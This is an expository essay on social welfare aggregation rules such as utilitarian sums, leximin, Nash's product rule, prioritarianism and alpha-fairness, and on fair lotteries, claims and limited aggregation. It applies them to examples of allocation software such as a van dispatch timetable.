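The sum rule ranks outcomes by u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where u₁ to uₙ are the recipients' welfare levels. Utilitarians recommended adding welfare levels long before anyone argued for it. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham said to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person but never defended summing. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for summing in the 1950s.

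Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about prospects, which are possible outcomes with probabilities attached. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out the theorem's three assumptions. The first is that what is good for each person follows expected utility theory, so every outcome has a number and a prospect is worth the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that what is good overall follows the same theory. The third, called ex ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

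A coin toss shows why these assumptions lead to addition. Suppose Ana and Ben each want a trip on Saturday. In the first prospect, both travel if the coin lands heads and neither travels if it lands tails. In the second, Ana travels on heads and Ben on tails. Each of them has an even chance of a trip in both prospects, so the prospects are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. The overall value of a prospect is the average value of its two outcomes, so the value of both travelling plus the value of neither travelling equals the value of Ana travelling alone plus the value of Ben travelling alone. If we set the value of neither travelling at zero, the value of both travelling is the sum of the values of each travelling alone.

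An egalitarian can reject the step that treats the two prospects as equally good. The first guarantees that Ana and Ben end up equally well off, while the second guarantees that they don't. Under ex ante Pareto, that difference cannot make one prospect better than the other.

The theorem produces a weighted sum but doesn't identify the weights (*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, 2026). For this reason, Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if well-being is comparable between people. A designer also can't avoid the theorem by slightly relaxing the Pareto assumption. Nascimento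 (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a rule violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a fixed amount, its scores stay within half that amount of a weighted sum.

In his second argument, Harsanyi imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone affected and who takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who could equally be Ana, Ben or Cal can expect 53.3 points from option 1, 48.3 from option 2 and 41 from option 3. If the points are utilities in the sense of expected utility theory, a rational observer chooses option 1. Harsanyi held that this observer's preferences are the moral ones, because not knowing who they will be makes the observer impartial.

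### The dispute over what Harsanyi added up

The utilities in Harsanyi's sum represent how good gambles are for people. Suppose that, for someone, 25 points of well-being for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Their utility could be the square root of their well-being, since the square root of 25 is 5, halfway between the square roots of 0 and 100. Adding such utilities can rank outcomes differently from adding well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome where two people each have 5 points of well-being with one where one person has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is the same in both, but the sum of the square roots is higher in the equal outcome.

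Harsanyi showed that overall good is a sum of utilities, but utilitarianism is a claim about the sum of well-being, and nothing in his theorems links utility to well-being. Sen based his objection on this gap. As quoted by Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), he said that the impartial observer theorem is "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and that the aggregation theorem, though more informative, is "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how a ranking can be written as a sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin add that economists who disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without examining it, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

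The objection changes which timetable is chosen. Adding the original numbers selects option 1. But if the van table measures well-being and every rider's attitude to risk matches the square root, the theorem supports adding the square roots of those numbers, which selects option 2.

Harsanyi replied that he saw no point in measuring welfare any other way. Greaves suggests that he may have wanted a scale observable in people's choices, while Sen was content to rely on introspection. She thinks neither attitude is quite right. In her view, "well-being" had no settled scale before decision theory existed, just as calling one box "twice the size" of another could refer to height, surface area or volume. If so, Harsanyi was free to set the scale using attitudes to risk, and on that scale his theorem did support utilitarianism.

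Her answer is weaker if another scale is equally well justified. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several. One is based on how many years in a middling state are as good as one year in a good state, which assumes that well-being adds up over a life. Another is based on how many people's small benefits would match one person's large benefit, which assumes that well-being adds up across people, the point in dispute. In the most general method, people rank exchanges, judging for example whether moving from x to y is a bigger improvement than moving from z to w. Someone who trusts those rankings has a scale that does not depend on risk, so Sen's question is a real one for them. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that two defenders of Harsanyi, John Broome and Mathias Risse, had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had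 overlooked, but he doubts that it is enough for a normative defence.

The case for adding the numbers depends largely on how the designer obtained them. If the riders answered questions about gambles, Harsanyi's argument supports adding their answers, given equal weights. If the numbers are satisfaction ratings or hours, adding them requires the further claim that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. Few people initially accept the implication that an even chance of doubling their well-being or reducing it to zero is exactly as good for them as declining the bet.

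### The worst-off rule and leximin

The worst-off rule ranks outcomes by min(u₁, …, uₙ). Another timetable that gave Ana 50, Ben 40 and Cal 38 would be better than option 3 for Ana and worse for nobody, but the rule would rank the two equally because Cal has 38 in both. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) therefore lists this rule among those that violate Pareto optimality.

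Leximin compares the worst-off positions first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on until it finds a difference. It is the only rule treating people alike that ranks every Pareto-dominated outcome below the outcome that dominates it, always favours a transfer that narrows the gap between a richer and a poorer person, and gives the same answer when everyone's scores undergo the same increasing transformation. However, leximin is not continuous. It ranks (38.01, 38.01, 38.01) above (38, 100, 100), so an error of a hundredth of a point in one person's score can decide what happens to everyone else.

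Engineers often present the worst-off rule as an application of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Chen and Hooker trace it to his difference principle, which permits inequality only as far as it benefits the worst off. Rawls, like Harsanyi, imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be. He thought they would judge each principle by the worst position it might put them in.

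Harsanyi argued against this way of choosing in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). In his example, someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst possible result of accepting the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash. A person who always chooses by comparing worst results must take the New York job, however small the chance of a crash.

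Rawls replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that the criterion of fair distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". He gave reasons for the criterion that did not depend on the rule, so the plane example does not count against them.

A different objection does apply to the distributive criterion, which is that it can require large losses for others in return for a small gain to the worst-off. Moving from option 2 to option 3 takes 15 points from Ana and 10 from Ben to give Cal 3. If a hundred other riders were in Ana's position, the worst-off rule would take 15 points from each of them for the same 3. Rawls's defenders can answer that he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, such as its laws, markets and taxes, and that he expected improvements for the poorest in a just economy to go together with improvements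 for others. He also compared people by primary goods, such as income, which is easier to observe than contentment. This partly answers Arrow, who asked in his review of the book how anyone could know enough about other people's welfare to apply such a principle.

These answers defend Rawls's theory better than they defend using the worst-off rule in software, because a van's timetable is not a basic institution and its welfare scores are not primary goods. A designer who wants to use the rule for a van needs a separate argument, for example that Cal cannot reach dialysis with a score of 35 but can with a score of 38.

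### The product rule

The product rule ranks outcomes by (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), where dᵢ is the fallback for person i. It comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in 1950 what two rational people would agree on if failure to agree left each with a known fallback. He made four assumptions:

- The two leave no mutual gain unused.
- If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally.
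- Changing the scale on which one person's utility is measured changes nothing.
- Removing options they would not have chosen anyway does not alter what they choose.

The proof starts by rescaling the two people's gains so that the outcome with the highest product becomes (1, 1). If the two can use lotteries to mix outcomes, no available pair of gains now adds up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair into (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. The first two assumptions select (1, 1) from the larger, symmetrical set of all pairs that add up to 2 or less. By the last assumption, removing the unavailable pairs doesn't change the answer, so (1, 1) is also the answer to the original problem.

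Mandal and Gan adapt a later version of this result, which ranks outcomes instead of predicting a bargain, to software that learns by trial and error. Their key condition is that the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio of what each person gets under one policy to what they get under the other. The product is the only rule that meets this condition, treats people alike, respects strict Pareto optimality and is continuous. The worst-off rule and sums weighted by rank both fail the ratio condition. This is an objection to them only for someone who accepts the condition, and a designer who knows that Cal's gain is larger than Ana's in some common unit has no reason to ignore that.

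Percentage changes in welfare also make the rule easier to understand. Moving from option 2 to option 1 raises Ana's welfare by 50 per cent and Ben's by 20 per cent, but lowers Cal's by 71.4 per cent. These changes add up to −1.4, so option 2 remains narrowly preferable. Moving from option 2 to option 3 lowers Ana's welfare by 25 per cent and Ben's by 20 per cent, and raises Cal's by 8.6 per cent. The total is −36.4, a clear loss.

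The same reading exposes a weakness, which is that tiny gains close to the fallback can justify enormous losses further from it. Someone who rises from 1 point above the fallback to 2 exactly offsets someone who falls from 90 to 45, because one doubles and the other halves. A defender can say that this is right if the fallback marks something as serious as having no transport at all, but then the fallback needs a moral defence, whereas Nash takes the bargainers' fallback as given. Rawls was more careful about his starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls judged whether an inequality benefits everyone by comparing it with an equal division of income and wealth. Measuring gains from an unjust present would carry over the unequal bargaining power that past injustices created.

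Mandal and Gan also find that whenever the worst-off rule can give everybody something, the product rule gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would have had under the worst-off rule. But they find the product rule harder to learn. The bound on the welfare the software loses while exploring grows exponentially with the number of people, unlike the bounds for the other rules. Much of that growth comes from the units, since a product of n numbers that can each reach H can reach Hⁿ. Measured as a share of the highest possible score, the bound for the product rule is only n times the bound for the worst-off rule.

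### Priority to the worse off

A designer can favour the worse off without considering only the worst-off person. Prioritarianism ranks outcomes by g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where uᵢ is person i's welfare and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The same gain in welfare therefore counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the view in the 1990s, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed it as a method for assessing public policy.

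Parfit distinguished this view from egalitarianism with an analogy. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, on the priority view, Cal's points count for more because Cal has little, however much Ana has. The levelling-down objection, that equality can recommend making someone worse off for nobody's benefit, does not apply to the priority view. Lowering Ana's welfare reduces her term in the sum and leaves the others unchanged, so on this view it is worse in every respect.

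Heidari and colleagues give an example in which ranking outcomes by equality alone gives the wrong answer, even though neither outcome is Pareto-dominated. Model A gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. An inequality index and the worst-off rule both rank A higher, although D gives one person only 0.02 less and makes the other four clearly better off. Summing the square roots of the benefits ranks D higher, as would almost any rule that gives moderate priority to the worse off.

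A harder problem for prioritarians arises when only one person is affected. Suppose Cal can have 40 points of welfare for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100, and the option with the highest expected welfare is best for Cal. The gamble is then better for Cal, by 50 to 40. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each final result scores the certain 40 at 6.3 and the gamble at 5, and so rejects the gamble even though it is better for Cal and no one else is affected. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi's theorem ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk, so a prioritarian must either hold that caution is best for individuals too or give up ex ante Pareto. Adler and several others give up ex ante Pareto but keep the Pareto condition for outcomes that have already happened.

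### Weights by rank, and whether bystanders matter

Egalitarians can avoid levelling down too, by building their concern into a formula that always rewards extra welfare. The generalised Gini rule lines people up from worst off to best off and ranks outcomes by

w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest welfare, u₍ₙ₎ is the highest, and no weight is larger than the one before it. Equal weights give the sum rule, and putting all the weight on the first position gives the worst-off rule. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, divided by 6 so that they add up to one, the four timetables score 40.0, 44.2, 39.8 and 37.0, so option 2 is first. Multiplying average welfare by one minus the Gini index is the same kind of rule, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 for three people.

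Cal's rank can change how much Ben's points count relative to Ana's, even when the choice does not affect Cal. Suppose one timetable gives Ana 60 and Ben 30, while another gives Ana 45 and Ben 38. If Cal has 10 under both, Ben is second from the bottom and Ana is at the top, so a point for Ben counts twice as much as a point for Ana. The second timetable therefore scores higher, 25.2 to 25.0. If Cal has 90 under both, Ben is at the bottom and Ana is in the middle, so a point for Ben counts only one and a half times as much, and the first timetable scores higher, 50 to 49.

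A rule is separable if people unaffected by a choice cannot influence it in this way. The sum rule, leximin and every prioritarian rule are separable, and so is the product rule as long as everyone's gains are positive. The plain worst-off rule is not separable, because it treats options as tied when the same unaffected person is worst off in all of them. Rank-weighted sums are separable only when the weights are equal.

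The practical case for separability is strong, because a dispatcher choosing between Ana and Ben should not need to know how well off everybody else in the city is, let alone everybody who ever lived there. An egalitarian can reply that inequality is a relation between people. If Cal has 90, Ben is the only person far below the others, but if Cal has 10, Ben is not, and it would be odd if this difference could never matter. The reply makes sense as a claim about value, but a designer who accepts it must specify exactly which people to include in the comparison.

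Rank weights have the advantage of not depending on where the welfare scale starts. Adding 50 points to everyone's welfare adds 50 to every option's score and leaves the order of the options unchanged. If we add square roots of welfare instead, the same change moves the choice from option 2 to option 1, because Cal no longer looks badly off in absolute terms. Among continuous rules that treat people alike and respect the Pareto condition, only the sum rule is both separable and unaffected when the designer changes the scale's unit and starting point in the same way for everyone.

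### One dial from the sum to the worst off

Heidari and colleagues list the conditions that lead to a practical version of priority. If a rule is continuous, treats people alike, rewards gains and is separable, it must add up some function of each person's benefit. If multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number must also leave the ranking unchanged, that function has to be a power or a logarithm. Engineers call the part of this family that never favours inequality alpha-fairness:

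- for α ≥ 0 other than 1, maximise the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α);
- for α = 1, maximise the sum of log u.

At α = 0 this is the sum rule, and at α = 1 it is the product rule with fallbacks of zero. As α grows without limit, it approaches the worst-off rule. α also sets the exchange rate between different people's gains. If one person has half the welfare of another, a small gain to the first counts 2^α times as much as an equal gain to the second, which is twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

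The family began in the control of communication networks. Frank Kelly and colleagues proposed the case α = 1 for allocating data rates in 1998, and Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand extended it to other values in 2000. Consider two cables laid end to end, each able to carry 1 unit of data per second. One long connection uses both cables, and each cable also carries one short connection. Each unit the long connection sends displaces one unit from each short connection, so the sum rule gives the long connection nothing and the network carries 2 units. The worst-off rule gives all three connections one half, for a total of 1.5. At α = 1 the long connection gets one third and each short one gets two thirds, for a total of 1.67. At α = 2 the long connection gets 0.41. Since the time needed to send a file is its size divided by the data rate, α = 2 minimises total sending time for files of equal size.

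The network can solve this problem without a central computer. Each cable signals a price that rises with congestion, and for α = 1 each sender sets its rate to one divided by the total price along its route. In the example, the price settles at 1.5 per cable, so the short connections each send at two thirds. The long connection faces a total price of 3 and sends at one third.

Outside networks, changing α can have effects the user did not intend. Chen and Hooker simulated a bank that divides a budget of 5,000 among 200 loan applicants, and defined an applicant's welfare as the loan multiplied by the predicted chance, p, that they would repay it. Until an applicant reaches the amount they asked for, the best loan is then proportional to p^((1−α)/α). When α is below 1, reliable applicants get larger loans. At α = 1 the exponent is zero, so everyone gets the same amount. Above 1, the applicants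 most likely to default get the largest loans, and in the limit someone with an even chance of repaying gets twice as much as someone certain to repay. In the simulation, the sum rule (α = 0) gave older applicants a larger share of what they had requested than younger ones, and the product rule (α = 1) narrowed that gap but was less efficient. A designer who raised α further to help disadvantaged applicants would give the most credit to those least able to repay it.

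Software trained only to maximise a total can still use these formulas. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, start from the software's existing estimates of each action's long-run value to each recipient. They add each estimate to what that recipient has received so far, calculate how much a chosen fairness measure would rise, and blend the result with the original estimate. Looking at one recipient at a time misses the benefit of leaving a resource for someone worse off, so they add a correction that discourages well-off recipients from taking it. They tested the method on ride-sharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation without retraining the software.

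### The van along the dial

The next table varies the formula's parameter for the van example. For each option, the last three columns show the welfare level that the rule would rank as equally good if all three riders had it. Option 4 always scores 37 because all three riders already have that level.

| α | Worth of a point at 35, in points at 60 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
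| 0 | 1 | **53.3** | 48.3 | 41.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | **50.0** | 48.1 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 46.2 | **47.8** | 40.9 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 37.8 | **47.2** | 40.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 23.5 | **46.0** | 40.8 |
| 8 | 75 | 11.7 | **40.4** | 40.3 |
| 9 | 128 | 11.5 | 39.8 | **40.2** |
| Limit | No limit | 10 | 35 | **38** |

The choice changes from option 1 to option 2 when α is about 0.39, and to option 3 when it is about 8.2. The second change requires extraordinary priority for the worse off, since the rule then gives a point for someone at 35 about 80 times as much weight as a point for someone at 60. A designer who finds that absurd has a reason to reject option 3 without settling on a value of α.

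Every α between 0.39 and 8.2 leads to option 2, and this agreement is useful in the same way. Two people who accept the welfare numbers and disagree only about whether α should be 1 or 3 would choose the same option. The rank weights of 3, 2 and 1 also lead to option 2, so the result does not depend entirely on the shape of the alpha-fair formula.

The width of the range depends on how the rules are labelled, so it does not measure how likely option 2 is to be right. If the same rules were labelled by α/(1 + α), which runs from 0 to 1, option 2 would win from 0.28 to 0.89. The width is also no argument against a convinced utilitarian or a convinced defender of the worst-off rule, who each have reasons for choosing one extreme of α. The range also depends on the available options and the welfare measurements. If Cal's welfare under option 1 were 20 instead of 10, the product for option 1 would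 be 108,000 and the rule would select that option at α = 1. All these rules use the same welfare table, so a mistake in the table can make them all select the wrong option, and their agreement is not evidence that the table accounts for every promise made to Cal and every need Cal has.

### When there is more to share

A rule is resource monotonic if nobody loses when the amount to be shared grows. Without this property, a rule could leave Ben worse off when the van company hires more staff, which would give him a reason to oppose the hiring.

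The simplest case is a single resource, such as water, that the system can divide as finely as it likes and that benefits each person less with each further unit. The sum rule, the product rule and every other setting of the dial pass the test here, because any extra water goes wherever it adds most to the score and nobody has to give anything up. The sum rule can fail when returns increase. If a little water is worth almost nothing to one farmer but a large amount would let them plant a second field, the rule may give all the water to a neighbour while it is scarce, then move it all to the farmer once there is enough for the field.

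Dividing several resources causes problems even without increasing returns. Each of Ana's trips takes one hour of the van and two hours of staff time, because she needs an assistant as well as the driver. Each of Ben's trips takes two hours of the van but only one hour of staff time, because the van waits for him while the driver does something else. With 12 hours of each resource and one point per trip, all three basic rules give them four trips each. The company then adds 12 hours of staff time.

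| Rule | Ana's trips | Ben's trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Product | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Worst-off | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Ben loses every trip under the sum rule and one trip under the product rule. He loses none under the worst-off rule, but all the new staff hours go unused. Matt and colleagues preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the product rule for solar power because of losses like Ben's.

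When capacity grows, the worst-off rule guarantees only that the lowest level of welfare will not fall, so a particular person can still lose. Suppose the van has one free seat. Ana would use it, but Ben and Cal will travel only together, so leximin gives the seat to Ana. If a second seat becomes free, leximin gives both seats to Ben and Cal, because that leaves one person behind instead of two. The extra seat therefore causes Ana to lose her trip, as it would under the sum rule.

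## Fairness as claims, rights and freedom from envy

Suppose the van company promised Cal the van on Tuesdays. The dispatch system could reach the welfare levels of option 2 with either of two timetables. The first keeps the promise, while the second breaks it but gives Cal equally useful hours on Thursdays. The sum, worst-off and product rules rank the timetables equally, but Cal has a complaint only about the second. A rule has to take account of what the company owes each rider to distinguish between them.

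### Claims and their strength

The philosopher John Broome defines a person's claim to a good as a reason to give it to them that is also a duty owed to them. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a claim can come from need, a property right or a debt of gratitude, but that not everyone who would benefit from a good has a claim to it. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they once helped, but not on many other people.

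Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates this with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, though they are for different amounts. If Romeo pays Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, each gets back half of what he lent. In Broome's theory, it would be just as fair to pay them 5 and 15, or nothing, because fairness depends only on how Romeo treats one compared with the other. Broome holds that paying nothing is wrong because it violates a separate duty to satisfy claims.

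Wintein and Heilmann would make that duty part of fairness. They call Abram's claim absolute, since Romeo owes him 20 regardless of what he owes others. Other claims depend on a comparison. If Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta worked three, and the project is worth 20, Anna's fair share is 5 and she has no complaint about the other 15. Together, however, Anna and Beta have an absolute claim to the full 20. Wintein and Heilmann's formula puts satisfying absolute claims as far as possible ahead of proportion. A system whose specification required only proportion could comply by giving everyone nothing.

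### Lotteries for a good that cannot be divided

Suppose the van has one free seat on Saturday, and Ben and Cal both have a claim to it. Broome proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, gives a formula that for a single good amounts to

chance of person i = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + sₙ),

where s₁ to sₙ are the strengths of the claims. If Cal's claim is twice as strong as Ben's, Cal's chance is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/3. The system could roll a die and give Cal the seat on any number from 1 to 4. If the seat is worth 20 points of welfare to Cal and 10 to Ben, the lottery gains 16.7 points on average, while giving Cal the seat outright gains 20. The 3.3 points are the price of not treating Ben as if he had no claim.

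With more than one seat, the designer also has to choose a procedure. One method is to repeat the weighted draw, removing each winner. If Ana joins with a claim as strong as Ben's and there are two seats, Cal's chance of getting a seat is 5/6, and Ana and Ben each have a chance of 7/12. Each draw is proportional to the remaining claims, but the overall chances are 10 to 7, not 2 to 1 like the claims. To make them 2 to 1, the system would have to give Cal a seat for certain and toss a coin between Ana and Ben for the other.

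Broome describes the chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Peter Stone and Tim Henning took this to mean that a chance stands in for the good itself, and objected that the loser still gets nothing. Piller answers that Broome's argument does not depend on chances being valuable. When claims are equal, a lottery's procedure treats people equally but its result does not, so a lottery is less fair than leaving the seat empty and fairer than simply picking someone. Holding the lottery is justified if filling the seat does enough good to outweigh the unequal result.

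The philosopher Brad Hooker raises another objection, about very unequal claims. If one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, a weighted lottery might give the second person one chance in a thousand of getting it. Hooker sees no reason to put the first person's life at even that small a risk.

The problem with a weighted lottery is the possible loss when the weaker claim wins, not the average loss. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) consider two cases in which two patients need the same kidney. Their chances of survival are 51 and 49 per cent in the first case, and 99 and 1 per cent in the second. Compared with choosing the likelier survivor, a lottery weighted by these chances lowers the expected chance of survival by 0.98 percentage points in both cases. But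 if the weaker claim wins, the loss is 2 points in the first case and 98 in the second. The average loss is larger, about 11 points, when the chances are 67 and 33 per cent.

Piller thinks that Broome can agree with Hooker. Holding a lottery risks satisfying the weaker claim, and refusing to hold one takes away the weaker claimant's chance. If the strengths of the claims are 51 to 49, taking away that chance is more unfair than risking the weaker claim winning. If they are 90 to 10, there is little chance to take away, and it would be seriously unfair if an afternoon off went to someone who had done a ninth as much work as a colleague. Broome recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal". The theory does not specify whether 2 to 1 is close enough, so a designer has to set the ratio beyond which the stronger claim wins without a lottery.

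Two critics object that nobody can calculate the weights, since nobody knows how much more an arm should count for than a finger. Sharadin replies that the lottery needs only the ratio between claims, which is sometimes clear, and that dividing grain in proportion to claims needs the same ratio. He regards measuring claims as a precondition for applying the theory, not as part of it. This protects the theory, but a specification still needs the ratio. Piller would give the person who might lose an arm between about 75 and 98 per cent of the chances, and suggests that a system could first draw a number from that range at random. If every number in the range is equally likely, the person's overall chance is 86.5 per cent, the same as if the designer had chosen the midpoint.

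### Randomising when a machine predicts the claims

Jain and colleagues add a reason that applies especially to software. An allocation system usually has to predict the strength of people's claims, and some predictions will be wrong. If it always selects the highest predictions, a person whose claim it underestimates has no chance. The harm is greater when several organisations use the same model. If four employers each interview the top quarter of the same ranking, three quarters of the applicants get no interview. If each employer instead chose a quarter of the applicants by a separate lottery with equal chances, about 32 per cent would get none.

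Jain and colleagues tested less drastic lotteries on 2003 Swiss data about unemployed people who had received no assistance, 44 per cent of whom were still out of work after a year. They imagined a programme for people who would otherwise stay unemployed that long, with places for a quarter of the group. When the programme selected the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 per cent of those selected had stayed unemployed. A partial lottery gave half the places to the people with the highest predicted risk and drew the rest from people on either side of the cut-off. This lowered the programme's success rate by only 0.8 per cent.

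They also retrained the model eleven times on different samples of the data. Anyone ranked in the top quarter by all eleven versions got a place, and the others entered a draw weighted by how many versions had ranked them there. For one type of model, this randomised 32 per cent of the places and reduced the success rate from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. Randomising the same number of places near the cut-off instead reduced it to 63.7 per cent.

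These losses are small partly because the predictions are a poor guide to who has the stronger claim near the cut-off. A more accurate model would increase the losses from a lottery and weaken the argument from uncertainty. The experiment does not measure how much welfare a lottery might lose, because the success rate counts people who would have stayed unemployed, not how much a training place would have helped them.

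### Whether the number of people matters

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek described a supply of a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people think we should save the five. Taurek denied that the larger number gives us any duty to do so, and said he would toss a coin. *Do Numbers Count?* (2021), a Pomona College guide for students, points out that Taurek did not think it would be wrong to give the drug to the five.

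Part of Taurek's argument concerns what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restates it for a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. On this argument, the owner of the arm may save it, and we ought to do whatever the owner ought to do, so we can't have a duty to save the life. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and the owner could make the second step false. An obvious difference is that the owner would lose an arm and we would not. An allocation system wouldn't bear the loss either, so a permission to favour oneself gives it no reason to disregard numbers.

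Taurek also argued that separate people's losses do not add up to a larger loss, because each of the five would lose only their own life. This applies whether a machine or a person makes the choice. The reply is that each of the five has a life to lose, and a coin toss gives them the same chance whether there are five of them or only one. The coin toss saves three people on average. A compromise is to draw one of the six names and save everyone who can share the drug with that person, which saves 4.3 people on average and gives each of the five a 5/6 chance of survival. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

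In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time. He rejects any principle to which some individual has a stronger objection than any other individual has to the alternative. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station, receiving extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so we should free him at once, however many people are watching. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted, perhaps not entirely seriously, that most people would agree.

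Comparing complaints differs from applying the worst-off rule. If a complaint is the number of points a rider loses compared with their best timetable, Cal's complaint about option 1 is 28 and Ana's about option 2 is 30. Minimising the largest complaint therefore selects option 1. The result changes to option 2 if Cal's points count 8 per cent more because Cal is worse off. Adding a hundred riders in Ana's position changes neither result, because complaints are never combined.

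Taken strictly, the method gives no reason to save two people rather than one, since the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon lets the additional person break the tie, because otherwise that person's presence would make no difference. However, ties are rare outside such examples. If we could prevent either one death or ten thousand cases of paralysis, comparing single complaints would still favour preventing the death.

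### Many small gains against one life

Limited aggregation is the view that numbers count in some of these choices and not in others. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, describes two choices. In the first, we can save either one person from death or some number of people from paralysis. In the second, we can save either one person from death or some number of people from a mild headache. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death but that no number of headaches would. If the sum rule counts a life as equal to a million headaches, a system that follows it will let the person die to prevent a million and one. Giving priority to the worse off raises the number of headaches required, but some number will still outweigh the death unless the formula gives a life infinite weight.

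The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that some gains are too small to count when someone else has much more at stake. If we can save only one of two people, and one choice would also cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat should not decide who lives. Voorhoeve (2014) turned this idea into a rule in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* A claim is stronger the more a person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The rule selects the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

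Defenders of adding everything up can reply that people already trade lives against headaches when they drive to the chemist for aspirin, since enough such journeys will eventually kill someone. The comparison is not exact, because each driver accepts a tiny risk for their own benefit, whereas the person in Tomlin's example faces certain death for the benefit of others.

The more serious difficulty is consistency. Tomlin points out that "the strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim anywhere in the choice or the strongest claim in the other group. A programmer would have to pick one. Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 1,000, a claim to avoid severe impairment 102 and a claim to avoid mild impairment 50. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the claim used for comparison. The claim to avoid mild impairment is then relevant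 to the claim to avoid severe impairment but not to the claim to avoid death.

| Groups | Comparison with the strongest claim anywhere | Comparison with the strongest claim in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 mild. B: 10 severe | Save A, 5,000 to 1,020 | Save A, 5,000 to 1,020 |
| The same, plus 1 death in A | **Save B, 1,020 to 1,000** | Save A, 6,000 to 1,020 |
| A: 1 death. B: 10 severe | Save B, 1,020 to 1,000 | Save B, 1,020 to 1,000 |
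| The same, plus 1 mild in A and a billion mild in B | Save B, 1,020 to 1,000 | **Save A, 1,050 to 1,020** |

Tomlin illustrates the case in the second row with a lifeboat crew on their way to save group A. When they learn that someone in the group is also dying, their ethics adviser tells them to turn the boat around, because the dying person's claim has made the group's other claims irrelevant. Under the alternative interpretation, shown in the last row, one mild impairment in group A counts while a billion mild impairments in group B do not, because the two groups' claims compete against different claims.

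Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, discusses a related objection by Joe Horton. In Hart's version, a hospital can help one dying patient or five who would each lose a limb, and it helps the five. In a separate choice between a hundred patients facing paraplegia and a thousand who would each lose a finger, it helps the thousand. Administrators then merge the wards of the two losing groups, and those of the two winning groups. The lost fingers must now be weighed against a death, to which they are irrelevant. Hart argues that a plausible version of limited aggregation must require helping the merged ward that contains the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia, although the hospital helped neither group before.

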